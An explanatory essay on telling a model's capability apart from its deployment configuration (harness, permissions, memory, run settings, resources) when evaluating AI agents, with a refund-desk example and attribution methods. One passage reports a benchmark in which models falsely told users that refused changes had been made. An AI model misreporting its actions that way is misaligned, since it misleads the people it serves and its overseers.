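# Telling a model's capability apart from its configuration when evaluating deployed AI

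## What a deployed AI system consists of, and why its results are misattributed

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the components around it. The model is a neural network that a developer has fitted to large amounts of text and other data. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, adds software to run it, decides what it may access, stores information for it and connects it to databases. Evaluators give the system tasks, or give it to people who have tasks, and measure the results. Those results depend on the whole system, but the decision based on them usually concerns one part, such as whether to buy a better model. Attribution means identifying which part produced the result.

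Suppose an online retailer puts an AI agent (a system in which a model uses software tools over several steps) on its support desk. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for her £40 back. The agent finds the order, reads the returns policy and correctly works out that the retailer owes her the money. It cannot issue the refund because the IT department gave it a login that can read the order system but not write to it, so it hands her over to a member of staff. At the end of the month, a manager finds that the agent settled none of 300 refund requests on its own and reports that the model cannot handle refunds. The retailer starts pricing a more expensive model, which would also be unable to issue refunds with the same login.

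The permission at fault is an ordinary setting. In IBM's order-management software, for instance, every tool that an AI agent can call has a property that makes it read-only or lets it write. A standard way of scoring such agents would reproduce the manager's zero. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) built from simulated customer-service conversations. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the one that correct handling would produce and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. The retail part has fifteen tools, seven of which write to the database. *τ-bench* did not test agents without those seven, but under its scoring rule any model that lacked them would score zero on every task that needs a return, an exchange or a cancellation. It could still score one on tasks that should leave the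 database unchanged. Someone who saw only the total could not tell this agent from one that has full access but understands refunds poorly.

### The parts, and one request on its way through them

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes the general point that one and the same trained model can support quite different systems, depending on what a product wraps around it. The parts have no settled names across the field. The following will do:

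- The model is the trained network itself, identified by a fixed version. Its weights, the numbers that training fitted, stay as they are while it is in use.
- The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, manages its context (the text it has in front of it) and decides when to stop. Many sources call it a scaffold.
- Run settings are the values fixed for each run, such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers, how randomly it picks its words and how many steps it may take.
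- Permissions are the actions the system is technically allowed to take, and those that need a person's approval.
- Memory is information the system keeps and feeds back to the model in later steps or sessions.
- Integration is the system's connections to an organisation's data, tools and working routines.
- People write the requests, approve or refuse actions, and use or ignore what comes back.

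The configuration is everything in this list that a deployer can set around the model, from the harness to the integration. The people are part of the setting, along with the tasks and the organisation.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent handles a request, and a customer support agent can work the same way. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do and when it must ask, and some facts about its surroundings, followed by the customer's message. If the list contains no refund tool, the model cannot issue a refund. Integration and memory can also cause errors. If the harness fetches last year's returns policy, the model will give the wrong answer even if it reads the policy correctly. It will also answer wrongly if a stored note confuses this customer with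 another. Customers can make the task harder before any software runs, for example by writing "my order" when they have three open.

The model then produces either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool. Its ability matters most directly at this step, though the run settings also matter. If they leave little room for reasoning, the model may skip a check it would otherwise make.

The system still has to execute any action the model requests. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's proposals from the actions that the system executes. The harness sits between the two, where it enforces permissions and budgets and handles errors. In the kettle case, the harness blocks a correctly formed refund request. With other permissions, the request might wait for a supervisor's approval until the customer gives up. The limits can also differ between tools within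 one agent. Bolin notes that Codex confines the commands that run through its own shell tool but leaves tools from outside servers to enforce their own restrictions.

The harness adds the result or error to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop can run hundreds of times for a single request. The prompt grows with each round, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute when it passes a set length. If the substitute omits the order number, the model continues without it. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

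Some harnesses check the agent's work before accepting it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a final check on simulated retail tasks. It blocked 83 of 137 wrong results, but also 16 of 92 correct ones. Because the check ran after the agent had acted, a mistaken refund could remain in place even if the check blocked the result. The check changed which results the system accepted without changing the quality of the work. Counting accepted results would therefore give a different score from counting correct results on the same runs.

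### Blaming the model for something else

The missing permission is the clearest example, but rules that a deployer writes on purpose can make a system look just as bad. *CARE* (2026), a paper on a deployed customer-service agent, includes a conversation about a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. When the system cannot tell which order the customer means, its rules permit only one reply, a request to pick the order from a list. The customer gets annoyed, never hears the status of the refund, and sees an order card from the wrong merchant. The paper points out that a judge relying on weak signals could read all this as failure, although the agent was following its rules. In another conversation from the paper, the customer names the merchant, but the agent reports on an order from a different one, and a human takes over without anyone having checked the right order.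 The two conversations look much alike, and an evaluator needs the rules and the record of tool calls to see that only the second contains a real mistake.

Memory problems are harder to spot because their effects appear in the model's own fluent sentences. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which corrupted shared memory was mistaken for model misalignment, and warns that operators may retrain a model when they should quarantine its memory. Retraining in such a case is expensive and leaves the corrupted memory in place. Companies that build their own models can face the same confusion. When users complained in early 2026 that Claude had got worse, the cause was three changes to the software and settings around the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

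The model can still be at fault, for example in what it tells the customer after the system has refused an action. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by running 19 models on 41 office tasks in a simulated company where no change could take effect. In most tasks, an attempted change returned an explicit error stating that the environment was read-only and that nothing had changed. In one task, the agent had to add a note to a patient's support ticket and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. The right response to the refusal was to tell the clinic that the update had failed. False claims about actions or records were the most common fault in the test, appearing in 290 of 2,304 answered runs. In a typical case, the model reported a change that the system had just refused.

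So the kettle case needs two scores. The refund went unpaid because of the permission, while whether the customer heard the truth about it depended mostly on the model. The configuration may also have contributed, because all 19 models ran in one harness and the instructions for most tasks did not mention that the company was read-only. A line saying so might have changed the count.

### Crediting the model for the harness's work

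The opposite error gets less attention, presumably because people don't complain about good scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a benchmark called ComtradeBench. The task is to collect trade records from a mock online service that returns errors, repeats rows and mixes in totals that don't belong. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

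The harness retried after errors, moved through the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model only a few blanks to fill in. The scoring was also flawed because it checked only the form of the submission and not whether the records were correct. An invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. When the researchers had the models make the decisions and scored the answers against the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 to 0.000.

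They then checked, with seven of the models on one task, whether either repair would have been enough alone. Better scoring alone did not separate the models, because with the old harness all seven submitted byte-identical files. Having the models do the work while keeping the old scoring did separate them, but it graded them badly. Llama-3.3-70B got 0.523 even though all its answers were wrong.

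They write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the harness and j the scoring rule. A leaderboard holds c and j fixed and lists S for many models, which encourages readers to treat the score as a property of m. That reading is safe only if the model, rather than the harness, makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure. If the harness makes them, the evaluator can either change the harness so that the model does, or report the score as that of the whole system.

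The repaired scores still depend on the configuration, though, so they don't directly measure the models' true ability. Llama fetched about 83% of the rows when the harness handled the paging and wrote the final file. It scored zero in the main test because it had to write out the records itself and submitted an empty file. That is a real weakness, but it is different from being unable to cope with a faulty service, and it doesn't matter to a deployer whose harness writes the file. Taking help away produces another configuration with its own peculiarities. "Capability" is therefore best kept for what a model can do under a stated range of configurations, and a single score, with or without help, measures only one configuration in that range.

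Even modest help from a harness can matter. In the retail experiments by Zhang, Xu and Chen, some runs included a task plan prepared in advance, while others included shuffled words from the company's policy, matched in length. The plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points over the shuffled text. The 90% interval is wide, from about 1 to 13 points, but the design is sound because it rules out the explanation that any extra text of that length would have helped as much. On an ordinary leaderboard, those points would have been credited to the model.

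### Why the model is the usual suspect

Results are misattributed partly because papers leave out details of what was run. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after failing to work out why two reports on nominally the same model, run in different harnesses, differed by about ten points. They scored each paper on how fully it describes what was run. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for four older benchmarks that involve no agent. A single auditor did the scoring in one pass, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it is believable that agent papers would score lower because an agent run has more parts to describe.

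The model is also often the only part with a public name. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Anyone can look up a model by name and compare its scores, but a retailer's table of access rights has no public name and no outsider has seen it. Published testing also focuses on the model. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card, the developer's own safety and testing report, written for the agent rather than the underlying model.

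An evaluator who wants to examine the other parts may find that no single party can see them all. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as a joint product, in which the platform company cannot foresee how customers will deploy the agent and the customer cannot inspect the model. In the kettle case, the model's developer, the platform company and the retailer's IT department would each have part of the explanation, while the manager who wrote the report had only a count of refunds. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, but that warning helps only people who can examine the task and the harness.

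### Trials, treatment effects and confounders

Suppose the retailer now installs the more expensive model and turns on write access in the same week. Refunds settled without staff rise from none to 60 in every 100, and the report attributes the increase to the new model.

Write access is a confounder here, meaning that it differs between the cases being compared and itself affects the outcome, so its effect gets mixed up with the effect of interest. The treatment effect is what happens to a request with the new model minus what would have happened to the same request without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one request. A randomised trial gets round this by assigning the treatment to requests or people by chance and comparing the groups' average outcomes. The only expected difference between the groups is then the tool itself, as the College of Policing explains in its advice on AI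 tools for British police forces.

"The tool itself" can still include more than the model. If every request randomly assigned to the new model also gets write access, the trial will correctly estimate the effect of the two together, but not the effect of either alone. To separate them, the retailer would have to assign the model and write access independently, which gives four groups. In a hypothetical example, neither model settles any of 100 refunds without write access, but with it the old model settles 55 and the new one 60. Introducing both together therefore adds 60 settled refunds per 100. The new model contributes 5 of those, and only when write access is on.

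Three bodies of research, all older than AI agents, deal with what can go wrong around such a trial. Research on implementation fidelity, the degree to which an intervention was delivered as intended, is about whether the people in the trial received what was being tested. Research on external validity is about whether a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings or versions of the treatment, such as another retailer with a different order system. Research on voltage drop, the shrinking of an effect between a pilot study and use at scale, is about how much of the gain is left once a system moves from one willing team to the whole company.

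## Deciding what the evaluation is meant to show

The retailer's result of zero out of 300 measures how much refund work the agent took off the support desk last month, but it doesn't show whether a better model would help. An evaluator therefore has to choose the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, before collecting any data, because that choice determines which systems to run and what to compare them with.

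### Four effects and the decisions that depend on them

Let Y(m, c, s) be the average outcome when model m runs in configuration c in setting s. We use an average because an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. For the retailer, Y could be the percentage of valid refund requests the agent settles correctly without staff. The definition of Y includes the scoring method, and changing the method can change which model ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, for example, human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, but a small AI judge's labels put GPT-4o first (Huang, 2026, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*).

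In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the software around it and the context of use. They imagine two medical assistants that no test of the model alone could tell apart, because both are built on the same one. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything.

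Four differences matter in practice. In the table, m₀ and c₀ are the old model and configuration, and m₁ and c₁ are the new ones. Y₀(s) is the outcome under current practice, which may involve no AI.

| Effect | Definition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | Y(m₁, c, s) − Y(m₀, c, s) | Which model to buy for an existing system |
| Changing the configuration | Y(m, c₁, s) − Y(m, c₀, s) | How to tune a deployment |
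| Adopting the package | Y(m₁, c₁, s) − Y₀(s) | Whether to adopt a product |
| Offering it to everyone | Average over all s of Y(offer, s) − Y₀(s) | What policy to set |

The last row includes the branch office that never opens the tool, which makes it an intention-to-treat effect.

Most of the trouble comes from mistaking one row for another. If the retailer attributes the result of a product trial to the model alone, it will buy the model, keep its old configuration and not get the improvement it saw in the trial. It could make the opposite mistake by testing a new model in a harness written for the old one and concluding that the product is poor, when the product might do well in the configuration its maker designed for it. The same configuration can also affect models differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three leading models with four sets of instructions, one of which told the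 model to help users check its answers. That set raised one model to the top of the researchers' scale for that kind of help but left another model's score unchanged.

In medicine, the same model has looked excellent or nearly useless depending on the comparison. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which GPT-4 working alone beat doctors with conventional resources by 16 percentage points on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 beat those with conventional resources by only 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later trial on the same cases, the doctor and the AI each made an assessment and the AI then combined the two. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. A hospital buying GPT-4 for its doctors to use could not infer how much they would improve from the 16-point result, because that result measured the model working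 alone.

A policy needs even broader evidence, including how the tool affects people's work. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, point out that benchmarks serve model developers, who want to know things like whether a model can solve a standard set of algebra problems, while a manager wants to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework. An algebra score would not have predicted the results of a workplace study they cite, in which employees with generative AI took on more tasks at once and found their work more fragmented.

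### When a configuration effect is still too vague

The effect of switching on even a single module can be defined in several ways. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews evaluations of tools and "skills", which are saved procedures that an agent can load. It borrows a checklist from ICH E9(R1), a guideline for clinical trials, under which an estimand must specify the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary measure and how to handle events that interrupt treatment. In the retailer's case, a customer might give up halfway or the agent might run out of steps. Dropping those cases gives a different estimand from counting them as failures.

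What an evaluation shows depends on which configurations it compares. Comparing an agent that has a skill library with one that has none shows whether to switch the library on. Comparing two ways of searching the library shows which search to use, but not whether the library is worth having. A module such as a skill library also uses computing power, so its benefit may come partly from the extra work the agent does. Zhang discusses a study of web agents in which the gains from added modules often disappeared when the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore do better to buy the extra steps, though someone with money to spare may still want the modules.

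Looking only at the runs in which the agent used the module can mislead, as an example from Zhang shows. Suppose that a module does nothing and that every run succeeds with probability one half, with or without it, but the agent happens to call the module in exactly the runs that succeed. Comparing those runs with separate runs that lacked the module gives 100% against 50%, an apparent gain of 50 points. Comparing all the runs in which the module was available with those that lacked it gives the correct answer, zero. The example is deliberately extreme, and in real data the bias could go either way.

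### Splitting a gain between the model and the configuration

Suppose now that the retailer has tested both models in both configurations and found these success rates:

| | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 50% | 85% |

Replacing both the model and the configuration adds 45 points, but how many of those points are attributed to the model depends on which is changed first. If the retailer changes the model first, the model adds 10 points (40 to 50) and the configuration then adds 35 (50 to 85). If it changes the configuration first, the configuration adds 20 points (40 to 60) and the model then adds 25 (60 to 85). Both accounts are correct. They differ because the two changes together add 15 points more than the sum of their separate effects (10 + 20). Those 15 points are the interaction, which occurs only when the new model runs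 in the new configuration.

The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses it in this way to divide the error in loan-loss forecasts among the models that produced them. Here there are only two orders, so the calculation is short:

- Model: (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points
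- Configuration: (20 + 35) / 2 = 27.5 points

The rule has a strong claim to fairness because, as *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, it is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and shares add when two games are combined. In this table, the rule gives each part its separate effect and half of the 15-point interaction. The interaction is split equally because all 15 points vanish if either part is missing, so the parts are interchangeable on those points.

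The Shapley value is a rule for dividing credit, not a way to discover an existing true share. Suppose the new model alone had scored 57.5% and the new configuration alone 67.5%, with no interaction between them. The Shapley shares would still be 17.5 and 27.5, but buying only the model would now add 17.5 points instead of 10. A buyer who knew only the shares could not tell the two situations apart.

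The shares also depend on how finely the system is divided. Suppose the new configuration consists of a new harness and new permissions, and neither has any effect without the other. Counting them as two parts gives six orders in which to add the model, harness and permissions. The model comes last in two of these orders and adds 25 points; in the other four it adds 10. Its share, the average over all six, falls from 17.5 points to 15, although the system and its results are the same.

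*Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) finds something similar in a coding system that can send each problem to one of 18 models. The credit each model gets from the system's routing preferences can differ from its Shapley value without either being wrong. Calculating the exact Shapley values required all 18 models' results on all 880 problems. Anyone with results that complete should publish them, since readers can use them to calculate each model's share of the credit but can't reconstruct the full results from the shares alone.

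### Capability as a maximum, an average or a worst case

The new model scored 50% in one configuration and 85% in the other, and an evaluator has to decide how to turn that range into a single statement about what the model is capable of. *State of What Art?* (2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this for differently worded instructions. The maximum suits a developer who is building one application and can choose the best wording, while the average suits a company presenting a new model to users who will word their instructions differently. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) studies a third, the result under the least favourable of several wordings that mean the same thing. This result matters most to a deployer who can't control the conditions and can't tolerate a failure.

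The same distinction applies to whole configurations, and it can change which model ranks higher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested models on 100 programming tasks in three harnesses. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5%, 56.5% and 65.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 55.0%, 58.5% and 63.5%. GLM-5.1 has the higher maximum, but GPT-5.4 has the higher average (59.0% against 58.2%) and the higher minimum. Gaps this small could be chance, as each combination was run only twice. Still, a claim that "GLM-5.1 is more capable" would need to define "more capable".

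Formal definitions of capability differ on this. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses an average over tasks and prompts, which must stay clearly above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it trying to. This is closer to the maximum because it excludes failures where the prompt doesn't get the model to attempt the task.

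The maximum is also what people usually mean by a model's "underlying capability", and no test can measure it fully. An evaluator can try only some of a practically endless number of configurations, and the best result among those can fall well short of the best possible. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with a basic set-up and 62.2% with a stronger one. An evaluator who tried only the basic set-up would have underestimated the model by almost half. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds.

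Run settings alone can keep a model's score well below its capability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. (A token is a word or part of one, and the budget limits how much text a model can process in one attempt.) On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and there were only 12 problems. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, at 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that already allows about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. Even this small gain doesn't prove that the models had reached their limit, since a different harness might use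 the extra tokens better.

A lower bound applies to the configuration that produced it, including any help the model had. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the task as solved if any of them was correct. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The retailer has no such source of feedback for refunds. A flawed scoring rule like ComtradeBench's gives no lower bound. The best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so *State of What Art?* advises checking the highest-scoring instructions on new examples.

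Testing can only give an upper bound on worst-case performance, because an untried configuration may do worse than any of those tested. If the range of configurations has no limit, worst-case performance is always zero, because the range includes a harness that never passes the customer's message to the model. Average performance is easier to estimate, provided that the evaluator says which configurations the average covers and how much weight each gets. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to choose the configurations and weights, and no standard answer exists.

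### Is it artificial to separate the parts?

One could reasonably object that asking how much the model contributed is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The retailer's customers deal with one system, whose designers chose the parts to work together, and in the two-by-two example a third of the gain can't be attributed to either part alone.

In their paper on disclosing the harness, Zhang and colleagues accept this as a description of deployment. They reply that choosing a deployment and comparing models are different tasks, and that people use the same benchmark score for both. On its own, the score is suitable only for choosing a deployment.

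In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences between scores reflect only what the evaluator wants to compare. Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves, based on the same kind of data, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. A good fit between a model and its harness is useful to someone choosing a system, but it is a source of error when ranking models.

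The objection holds for a buyer choosing between two finished products that it can't alter, because that buyer needs only the package effect. It fails when one part can change without the others, which happens whenever a supplier withdraws a model and the retailer has to replace it. That swap has a real effect, which in the example is 10 points in the old configuration and 25 in the new one. The objection is still right that no single "model effect" holds in both configurations.

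Public leaderboards rarely provide enough evidence for a claim about models alone. Huang notes that such a claim would require testing each model in several harnesses and each harness with several models. Even for complete systems, a higher rank is often weak evidence of better performance. Two of the top entries on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. Huang treated a pair of systems as distinguishable only if the gap between them was at least two percentage points and its 95% interval excluded zero. By that rule, 39 of the 45 pairs in the top ten were too close to call. With a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, all of them were.

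### Putting the claim in writing

Two proposals from 2026 would make evaluators commit earlier to what an evaluation is meant to show. Lin proposes using the deployed configuration as the unit of analysis, rather than the base model or a sample of chat. An evaluation would specify the prompts, run settings, tools, memory and workflow under which a capability appeared, then test whether the capability persists when they change. This would make it harder to present an effect of the whole configuration as an effect of the model alone. The proposal doesn't specify what to compare the configuration with, or which cases to count.

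In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) address that gap with an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. Their examples come from self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in California had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions on which the automated system stopped driving. A league table based on these reports would be misleading, because the companies drove different cars on different routes and the reports left out tests in other states and on private roads. A company could also improve its figure by choosing easier streets. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

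Federal crash reports count crashes but not the miles driven, so a larger fleet will tend to look more dangerous. Several reports can also describe the same crash. A study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo, a robotaxi company, compares the crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. This is much better evidence, but it depends on matching the roads and driving conditions, and it relies on the company's own data. Lin and colleagues see no easy way to avoid that reliance, because the organisation with the best records often has the most to gain from the result.

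The contract has five parts. In three of them, the evaluator defines the capability and shows that the outcome represents it, states the number of opportunities for success or failure, and says which conditions the claim covers. The other two describe how events come to be recorded, and who controls access to them and chooses the comparison. The idea is untested and was developed for one industry. But trying it takes little effort, and using it would have exposed the mistake in the kettle case before the retailer started pricing models.

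The retailer's contract might state that, with write access switched on and everything else unchanged, the new model settles more valid refund requests correctly than the old one. It would cover one month of requests to the UK store. Requests that customers abandon would count as failures, since otherwise an agent could raise its score by wearing customers down until they gave up. Someone outside the team that wants the new model would check a random sample of requests against the order records.

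## Recording the configuration that was tested

The retailer's contract allows only the model to differ between the two runs. To show that nothing else differed, someone has to write down the rest of the system before the first run, in enough detail for a colleague to rebuild it. The easiest way is to start with the model and work outwards.

### What to write down

The record needs the exact model version because one product name can cover several. "GPT-4" has covered at least four versions that perform differently, as Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. The record also needs the sampling settings, which can affect accuracy. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers submitted each of four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times at five temperatures (levels of randomness). When the case included findings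 from a physical examination, the leading diagnosis was right every time at temperature 0 but only 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. A hospital that tested the model at temperature 0 and deployed it at temperature 1 might think it had received a worse model.

Reasoning effort needs its own entry, because a product's default can drop from high to medium between two tests and make the second model look weaker.

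The provider, the company whose servers run the model, may not be its developer. According to *HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, two providers that advertise the same model can add different instructions and handle long inputs differently. The method of access also matters, because a chat website may add hidden instructions or web search that a program calling the model directly would not get.

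The evaluator should record the harness version and keep a copy of every prompt. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 coding agents and found that they gave the model between 0 and 37 tools and used seven different ways of shortening a long conversation. An entry such as "a standard coding agent" therefore gives very little information about the harness. *AgentCompass* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, re-tested seven models in a common framework. GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its official result on SWE-Bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on a search benchmark. The paper suggests that different harness versions or adaptations may have caused these gaps, but it can't confirm this.

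A tool can look useless because the prompt is missing one sentence. In early runs by Menzo and colleagues, GPT models in the Codex harness never called the physics tools. The researchers then added a short instruction saying that the tools were available and preferable where they applied. Claude models in Claude Code used the tools without that instruction.

The tools themselves can make a larger difference. On eight kinds of particle-decay calculation, Claude Haiku 4.5 fully solved the problem in 6 of 80 runs with general tools and 63 of 80 with specialised ones. The specialised set-up also included instructions to use the tools and ran on a slightly different version of Claude Code. Neither difference seems likely to explain the whole gain, but readers can judge that only because Menzo and colleagues disclosed both.

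The record of the context limit should include what happens when the agent reaches it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on disclosing the harness, the most basic harness allowed about 200,000 tokens and kept every earlier step. Some runs failed because the agent lost track of relevant facts in the long history. The two better harnesses allowed only 32,000 tokens but summarised old steps and retrieved useful ones.

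For a system with memory, the record should include a copy of what the memory contains when the test starts. If the retailer tests the old model first and leaves memory on, the new model will start with notes from a month of refunds, and some of its improvement will come from those notes.

To record permissions, the evaluator should test what the login can actually do, since a written policy would not have revealed the read-only login in the kettle case. The evaluator should also record where approval is needed, who gives it, and how long it usually takes.

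Connected data can change during a test even if nobody changes the agent. If a colleague corrects an error in the returns policy halfway through, later requests become easier. Menzo and colleagues recommend recording the document collection, the search settings and the text each search returned. They also turned off web search in Claude Code for one set of tests so agents couldn't find existing solutions online.

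Time and cost limits determine when the harness stops a run. A slow provider can make an agent exceed its time limit even if every step is correct. The remaining field, computing resources, can change a score by more than the gap between leading models.

### One model under six resource settings

Anthropic found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the public leaderboard. Faults in the test machines also caused up to 6% of tasks to fail. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traced the mismatch to how the company's system enforced resource limits.

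Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The software that manages containers takes two values, the amount it guarantees and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory could end a run, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the unlimited one (p < 0.01).

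Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points, to 0.5%, and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents doing things that the tighter limits had prevented, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

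One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a full set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they write any solution code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A memory limit can therefore systematically favour one model over another.

The design supports a causal conclusion, since only the resources changed. It is less certain how far the size of the effect generalises. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction, but of varying size, in its other models, and didn't test other companies' models rigorously. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

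Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the limit so that scores at the two are statistically indistinguishable, and publishing both. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match. Its staff noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the provider's servers responded more slowly when busy, but they didn't measure this formally. Recording start times is easy and would let others check for this effect.

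### Two published schemes

The Harness Card, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, divides a harness into seven layers. HEPTABench, from October 2026, divides an evaluation into six factors that researchers can vary separately, plus "recorded controls" that they normally hold fixed. HEPTABench uses "scaffolding" to mean the instructions and materials supplied with a task, not the harness.

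| What to record | Harness Card layer | HEPTABench factor or control |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and run settings | None | Model |
| Provider | None | Provider |
| Task and scoring | Execution, in part | Task |
| Prompts | Not named | Scaffolding; harness |
| Tools | Tool | Tools and skills; harness |
| Context limits | Context | Harness |
| Memory | Context | Not named |
| Connected data | Context, in part | Tools and skills |
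| Retries and stopping | Scheduling | Harness |
| Checks on output | Verification | Not named |
| Permissions and approvals | Governance | Recorded control |
| Memory and processor limits | Not named | Recorded control |
| Time limits | Execution | Recorded control |
| Logs | Observability | Trial record |

The Harness Card describes the software in more detail than HEPTABench does but covers less of the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues report their models' settings separately, so readers can't tell from the card alone whether two tests used the same model. The card also has no explicit field for memory or processor limits, so the runs with the strictest and most generous limits in Anthropic's experiment could have had identical cards.

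Unlike the card, HEPTABench records both the configuration the evaluator requested and, where available, the one that actually ran. This is useful because the two can differ when a model name points to a newer version or a tool has been updated.

Neither scheme has a field for who the users are, what training they received or how they use the output in their work, though the card includes human approval points and HEPTABench records interventions by the evaluator. The omission makes sense for benchmarks that run without users. But on a support desk, an agent that waits a day for approval of each refund will settle fewer refunds than one whose supervisor approves them within a minute.

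### What clinical trials have to report

In medicine, a 2020 standard called CONSORT-AI covers these gaps. It adds 14 items to the general checklist for reporting randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, 2020). Under the item on versions, researchers state which version of the AI system they used, whether it matches the one in the earlier studies that justified the trial, and whether it changed during the trial and, if so, how and why.

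Under other items, researchers describe how they obtained and selected the AI's input data, and how they handled missing or poor-quality data. Examples might be a blurred scan in a hospital or a message with no order number on the support desk. Dropping such messages from the test would make an agent look better than one that had to handle them.

The items on human interaction cover the expertise and training users need, how the AI's output contributed to decisions, and any departure from its planned use. Liu and colleagues explain that without this information, it may be unclear whether an error came from the AI or from a person who didn't follow the procedure.

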